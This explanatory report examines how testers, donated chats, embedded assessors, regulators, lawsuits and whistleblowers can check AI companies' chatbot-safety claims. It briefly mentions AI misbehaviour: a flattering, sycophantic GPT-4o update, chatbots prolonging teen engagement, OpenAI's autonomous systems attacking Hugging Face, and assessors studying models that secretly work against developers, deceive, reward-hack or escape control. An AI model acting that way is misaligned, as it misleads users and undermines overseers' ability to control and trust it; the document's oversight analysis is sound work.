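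Testers also need many more replies, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. In a conventional comparison, they would need about 310 independent replies per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 33% to 23%, and about 3,200 for a fall from 77% to 74%. They could get 3,200 replies by running the 201 prompts 16 times each, though repeated answers to one prompt are less informative than answers to new prompts.

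Clinicians should score the replies without knowing which version produced them. This would be difficult with ChatGPT for Teens, because its replies were so much shorter that a clinician might guess which ones were its. Testers should at least shuffle the replies, have several clinicians score each one, and report how often they agreed.

Published transcripts would let readers judge borderline cases for themselves, though testers should keep some prompts secret. Testers should also record the date, account type and settings for every conversation, since a later tester can't recreate a version the company has withdrawn.

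Even a test like this could not show how often real users are harmed. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 26% of chosen crisis prompts. If one conversation in 1,000 resembles those prompts, it mishandles about one conversation in 3,800. If one in 100 does, it mishandles about one in 380. Only the company knows how common such conversations are, and a mishandled reply may not hurt anyone.

Testers also cannot discover why a company made a change. In 2025 Common Sense Media complained that chatbots ended their replies with questions that kept teenagers talking. By September 2026, ChatGPT for Teens had almost stopped asking questions, and the testers objected that it no longer checked whether a teenager was safe. The two complaints are compatible, because "Have you taken anything?" serves a different purpose from "Want to hear more?" But testers cannot tell from the replies whether OpenAI removed the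 questions to answer its critics or to shorten replies, or whether they disappeared as a side effect of a new model.

### Chats that users donate

Researchers can learn more about actual use when people donate their chats. The transcripts behind Moore and colleagues' test contain 391,562 messages from people who reported psychological harm related to their chatbot use. Each conversation reflects the product version and chat history the person had at the time. Researchers can follow a conversation over weeks and see whether a delusion began with the user or the chatbot, which they couldn't learn from a list of prompts.

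However, the researchers sought people who had come to harm, so these people's chats can't show how common such harm is. The collection is also dated, since 89.5% of its chatbot messages came from GPT-4o.

A random sample of ordinary users would give a better estimate of frequency, but it would have to be large. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07%, 10,000 donors would include about seven people with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, or three or four if people in distress were half as likely to take part.

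Privacy limits what researchers can share even when donors consent. Moore and colleagues used software to replace names and other identifying details, then had eight team members check the passages by hand. They released only passages of up to 20 messages because they could not reliably remove identifying details from longer ones. Other researchers therefore can't use the released data to study the effect of those extra 350 messages.

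## Can auditors, laws and courts check what companies claim?

Outsiders can learn how ChatGPT behaves by testing it or studying donated chats, but they need OpenAI's records to learn which usage figures its managers saw before releasing it. A company can choose to show outsiders its records, a law can require it to report, or a court can order it to give documents to the opposing side in a lawsuit. Employees also sometimes disclose information without permission.

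### METR at Anthropic

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whom a company lets into its internal systems within an agreed scope. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

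METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

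Readers therefore could not fully check the conclusion. But the access did expose a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. In a public report in August, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under two times and said that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement wasn't false, but it was more definite than the private one, and testing Claude could not have revealed that difference.

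METR had also criticised Anthropic before it had this access. In May METR (2026) judged the evidence in part of an earlier risk report inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the report's conclusion because other evidence supported it. METR reviewed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact anything, but it redacted nothing. Reviewers who hope for another invitation may still soften their criticism in advance if a company has a veto, even if the company never uses it.

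### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI used to give outside testers much less freedom. Contract extracts in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show that testers needed written approval before publishing. The contract terms were also confidential.

Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Ten days after the promise, OpenAI published principles for assessors that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

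The table summarises the agreements, based on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the passages from OpenAI quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
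| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks, unpaid, no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. In return, Transluce may report what OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

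Apollo has a similar right to explain its limits, and OpenAI cannot ask it to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But the rules on talking to employees are tight. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

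Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. The pilots clearly fall short of Altman's promise, but the assessors can say so in public, which is an improvement on the 2025 contracts.

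### What the assessors are not examining

None of these arrangements is set up to examine engagement targets, decisions to launch consumer products or users' well-being. OpenAI described the first assessments as covering "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Transluce comes closest, since a good test for manipulation might catch a chatbot that pressures people to keep chatting. METR might find sycophancy in the training run it studies. But neither has the job of finding out whether usage figures influenced a launch.

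The restrictions would also make such a question hard to answer. When OpenAI was preparing to release HH, the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, staff reportedly discussed its sycophancy in a Slack channel. An assessor under the present terms could not have read that channel. If a member of the Model Behavior team had described the discussion to Apollo, Apollo would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before publishing it.

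The present scope is sensible because the assessors specialise in AI systems that might escape their developers' control, which could do far more damage than flattery. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by AI governance researchers, recommended starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside companies, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment. The proposal was fairly ambitious, calling for detailed reports at least every quarter, but it did not list users' well-being among the minimum areas to assess.

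A company could extend the same arrangement to launch review. The assessor would read the A/B results, the testers' notes and the messages in which managers made their decision. The company would have good reason to redact return rates, because competitors would want to see them, but the assessor could still report, without giving the rate, that managers had chosen the version with the highest return rate over the testers' objections.

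More than 40 state and territorial attorneys general had already asked for independent audits in a December 2025 letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and Replika's maker. They wanted outsiders to check for "sycophantic and delusional outputs", and to be able to examine models before release and publish without the company's approval. The letter had no legal force. OpenAI's pilots mostly cover different subjects and leave the company more control over publication than the letter proposed.

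### What the FTC can demand

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to answer its questions, and knowingly giving it a false answer is a crime. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release.

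These questions address the commercial pressures on safety tuning much more directly than the embedded assessors' work does. But the answers go to the FTC, not to the public. The law bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so a particular chatbot's retention figures would probably not be released. The FTC can publish general findings.

It can also be slow. The FTC began a similar inquiry into social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029, several model generations too late to help people decide whether to trust the current ones. The FTC can bring a case sooner if it finds grounds, since such an inquiry does not prevent it from enforcing the law.

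### California and the other states

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations, with exceptions for products such as customer-service bots. Companies must have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts, and they must publish its details online. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours.

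From 1 July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must describe their procedures and state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. The office will publish data from the reports, so the first public figures, covering 2026, should appear in the second half of 2027.

The law does not require a company to report how many users it has or how many people in distress its system missed, so the counts it does report will be as hard to interpret as OpenAI's police referrals. Legislators removed three provisions from earlier drafts: regular outside audits, reports on how often the chatbot itself raised the subject of suicide, and limits on unpredictable rewards that encourage heavier use. A user injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

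According to the *Supplementary Report* (2026) from JCOTS, a commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, legislators in more than 30 states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026. By the end of July, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, mostly to address risks such as dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking. Ten of the new laws had provisions for minors. Some states concentrated on minors because a White House order discouraging state AI laws made an exception for child safety, so adults may have gained less protection.

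Companies' safety claims remain hard to check under the new laws. In August JCOTS found that commercial chatbots still lacked "independent, verifiable safety testing" and incident reporting. It also conceded that there was little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, which opponents of regulation could reasonably cite as a reason to wait. But companies hold much of the data researchers would need, so JCOTS recommended that Virginia require them to disclose more while the science develops.

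A duty to publish a procedure is also much weaker than a duty to prove that it works. OpenAI had publicly described its alerts for parents, but when Common Sense Media tested them, the alerts its testers expected never arrived.

### European duties

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting a vulnerability such as their age. It also requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that lists harmful manipulation among those risks, while Meta refused to sign. Under the code, companies send their full reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. If a company gives the Commission misleading information about one of these models, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of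 its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's Digital Services Act makes more information public. It applies in full to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission. These companies must assess risks to users' mental well-being every year, pay for an independent audit, and publish the assessment and the audit report with confidential parts removed. Each company chooses its own auditor, but the law sets what the audit must cover.

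These duties cover Instagram, Facebook and X, so they extend at least partly to the chatbots built into them. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions. The law fits standalone chatbot apps less well, because it was written for services that spread users' posts or search the web. ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, but a private conversation about, for example, a divorce may not count as a search.

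### The states' deception suits

On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts the company's marketing with reports of harm. OpenAI had told parents that ChatGPT was suitable for teenagers and had called safety "core to our mission". Florida alleges that the product was unreliable and dangerous, and that OpenAI knew it.

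Under this theory, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. It need not prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is often the hardest part of a wrongful-death suit. OpenAI's internal tests become central evidence because they help show whether a claim was true when the company made it. The theory can succeed, since a New Mexico jury had already found that Meta misled people about the safety of Facebook and Instagram.

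Florida's complaint is not strong evidence on its own. The state claims direct knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It pleads its other allegations "upon information and belief", meaning it believes them to be true. These include the allegation that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features to release. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, the complaint cites a study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events. That study covered several companies' products and did not measure their safety for teenagers.

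The complaint also quotes the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. "Making the money for us sounds great and all," he wrote while considering a switch to a for-profit structure. According to Florida, executives were discussing the switch as early as 2017, about five years before ChatGPT existed, so the diary is poor evidence about any decision on the chatbot's safety. But it shows that a document made public in one case can be quoted in another.

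Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explained in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated their suits, used the same counsel and included long identical passages. The complaints should therefore not count as eight independent investigations that reached the same conclusion.

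These states, too, mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. They allege that it created a false appearance of safety through its non-profit status, its app's age rating, and a broken promise to devote more computing power to safety research. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

The states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human feelings as evidence that OpenAI tried to increase engagement and make users dependent. The public evidence on the HH version supports a weaker claim, because it does not show that managers chose HH for its flattery.

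### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI set out its defence most fully in an earlier case, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself. It denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards and using ChatGPT without a parent's consent.

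These arguments are about who or what caused a death, so they are less useful against a claim of deception. They may help the states a little, because a parent who has read that a product is safe for teenagers might not expect a determined teenager to get past its protections. But OpenAI has better arguments. Courts often treat general statements such as "core to our mission" as opinion rather than a testable promise. ChatGPT also displays a warning that it can make mistakes, and OpenAI publishes system cards that include some bad results. A court would have to decide whether those warnings reached the people who saw the advertising, since few parents read system cards.

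If the states win, the penalties could be substantial without threatening the company. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted 75,000 violations, as the jury did in New Mexico, the maximum would be

75,000 × $10,000 = $750 million

or nearly 4% of a year's revenue at the rate OpenAI had reached by the end of 2025, about $20 billion. Florida has about ten times as many people as New Mexico, so its count could be much higher. A court order to change the product might matter more than the money.

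Deception law punishes false statements, so it may also lead a cautious company to make fewer statements. OpenAI's rivals similarly avoid bad headlines by not publishing estimates of how many of their users are in distress. Laws that require every company to publish the same figures would remove the advantage of saying nothing.

### What discovery can expose

In discovery, the states can demand documents that no outside tester could obtain. They could ask for HH's return rates, the Slack messages about its flattery, the record of who approved the launch, and the test results OpenAI had when it told parents that ChatGPT was safe. They can also question managers under oath. Meta's internal messages about romantic chatbots became public through discovery in New Mexico's suit.

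But lawyers may receive thousands of documents that the public never sees. Judges commonly let companies mark material as confidential during discovery, and may seal parts of what the parties later file. The documents that do become public are ones an opponent picked to win a case. OpenAI can file others in reply, and readers get a fairer picture if a case reaches trial, where both sides present evidence and a judge or jury decides what it proves.

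Many lawsuits settle before trial. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death, along with several others, and did not disclose the terms. A settlement can be the right choice for a grieving family, but it may keep the company's unpublished records from the public. States sue on the public's behalf, so they are somewhat freer to insist on changes and publication.

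Discovery is also slow. Meta's messages about chatbots became public 25 months after New Mexico sued. If Florida's case moved at the same speed, comparable records from OpenAI would appear in July 2028.

### Staff who disclose things themselves

Employees revealed much of what outsiders know about these decisions. Current and former staff told reporters about HH's return rate and OpenAI's Code Orange, and former xAI workers described the push to increase user active seconds.

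Staff can reveal problems that no company would ask an assessor to examine and no legislator would think to ask about. But their disclosures are irregular because they depend on someone being troubled enough to speak. An engineer may know that testers objected to a launch but not why managers overruled them. People who leave in anger are also more likely to talk than those who stayed and thought the decision reasonable.

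Legal protection for such people is patchy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some staff who report catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A designer who thinks a chatbot is making lonely people more dependent would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. Those laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and it is usually legal for a chatbot to flatter its users.

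Companies can also give employees a financial reason to stay silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away equity that departing employees had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped the terms after a public outcry.

### How the four sources compare

The table compares the ways of seeing inside a company.

| | Invited assessors | Legal duties | Lawsuits | Staff disclosures |
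|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scope? | The company, in talks with the assessor | Legislators or a regulator | The opposing sides, within a judge's limits | The employee and the reporter |
| Who sees the raw data? | Approved assessors, in agreed areas | A regulator that demands it, or nobody outside if the law asks only for totals | The opponent's lawyers and experts | Whoever had access at work, and perhaps a reporter |
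| Who may publish? | The assessor, after the company has sought redactions | The regulator or the company, often only in summary | Either side, unless a judge seals the material | News outlets, though staff may break a contract by talking |
| What happens if a claim proves false? | The assessor can usually say so, but cannot impose a penalty | Fines, damages or prosecution, depending on the law | Penalties, damages or a court order | Bad publicity, and perhaps an investigation |

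Employees and lawsuits have so far revealed more about commercial pressure on consumer chatbots than assessors or reporting laws have, partly because OpenAI's pilots are only weeks old and California's first reports are not yet due. But the assessors are studying different questions, and California will collect counts of referrals, not the reasons for a launch. More time alone will therefore not resolve the question about HH.

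The sources can also make up for one another's weaknesses. The eight states drew on whistleblowers' accounts in their complaints. A lawyer who has read that a Slack channel existed can ask for it by name, and its messages would show whether the employees remembered it correctly.
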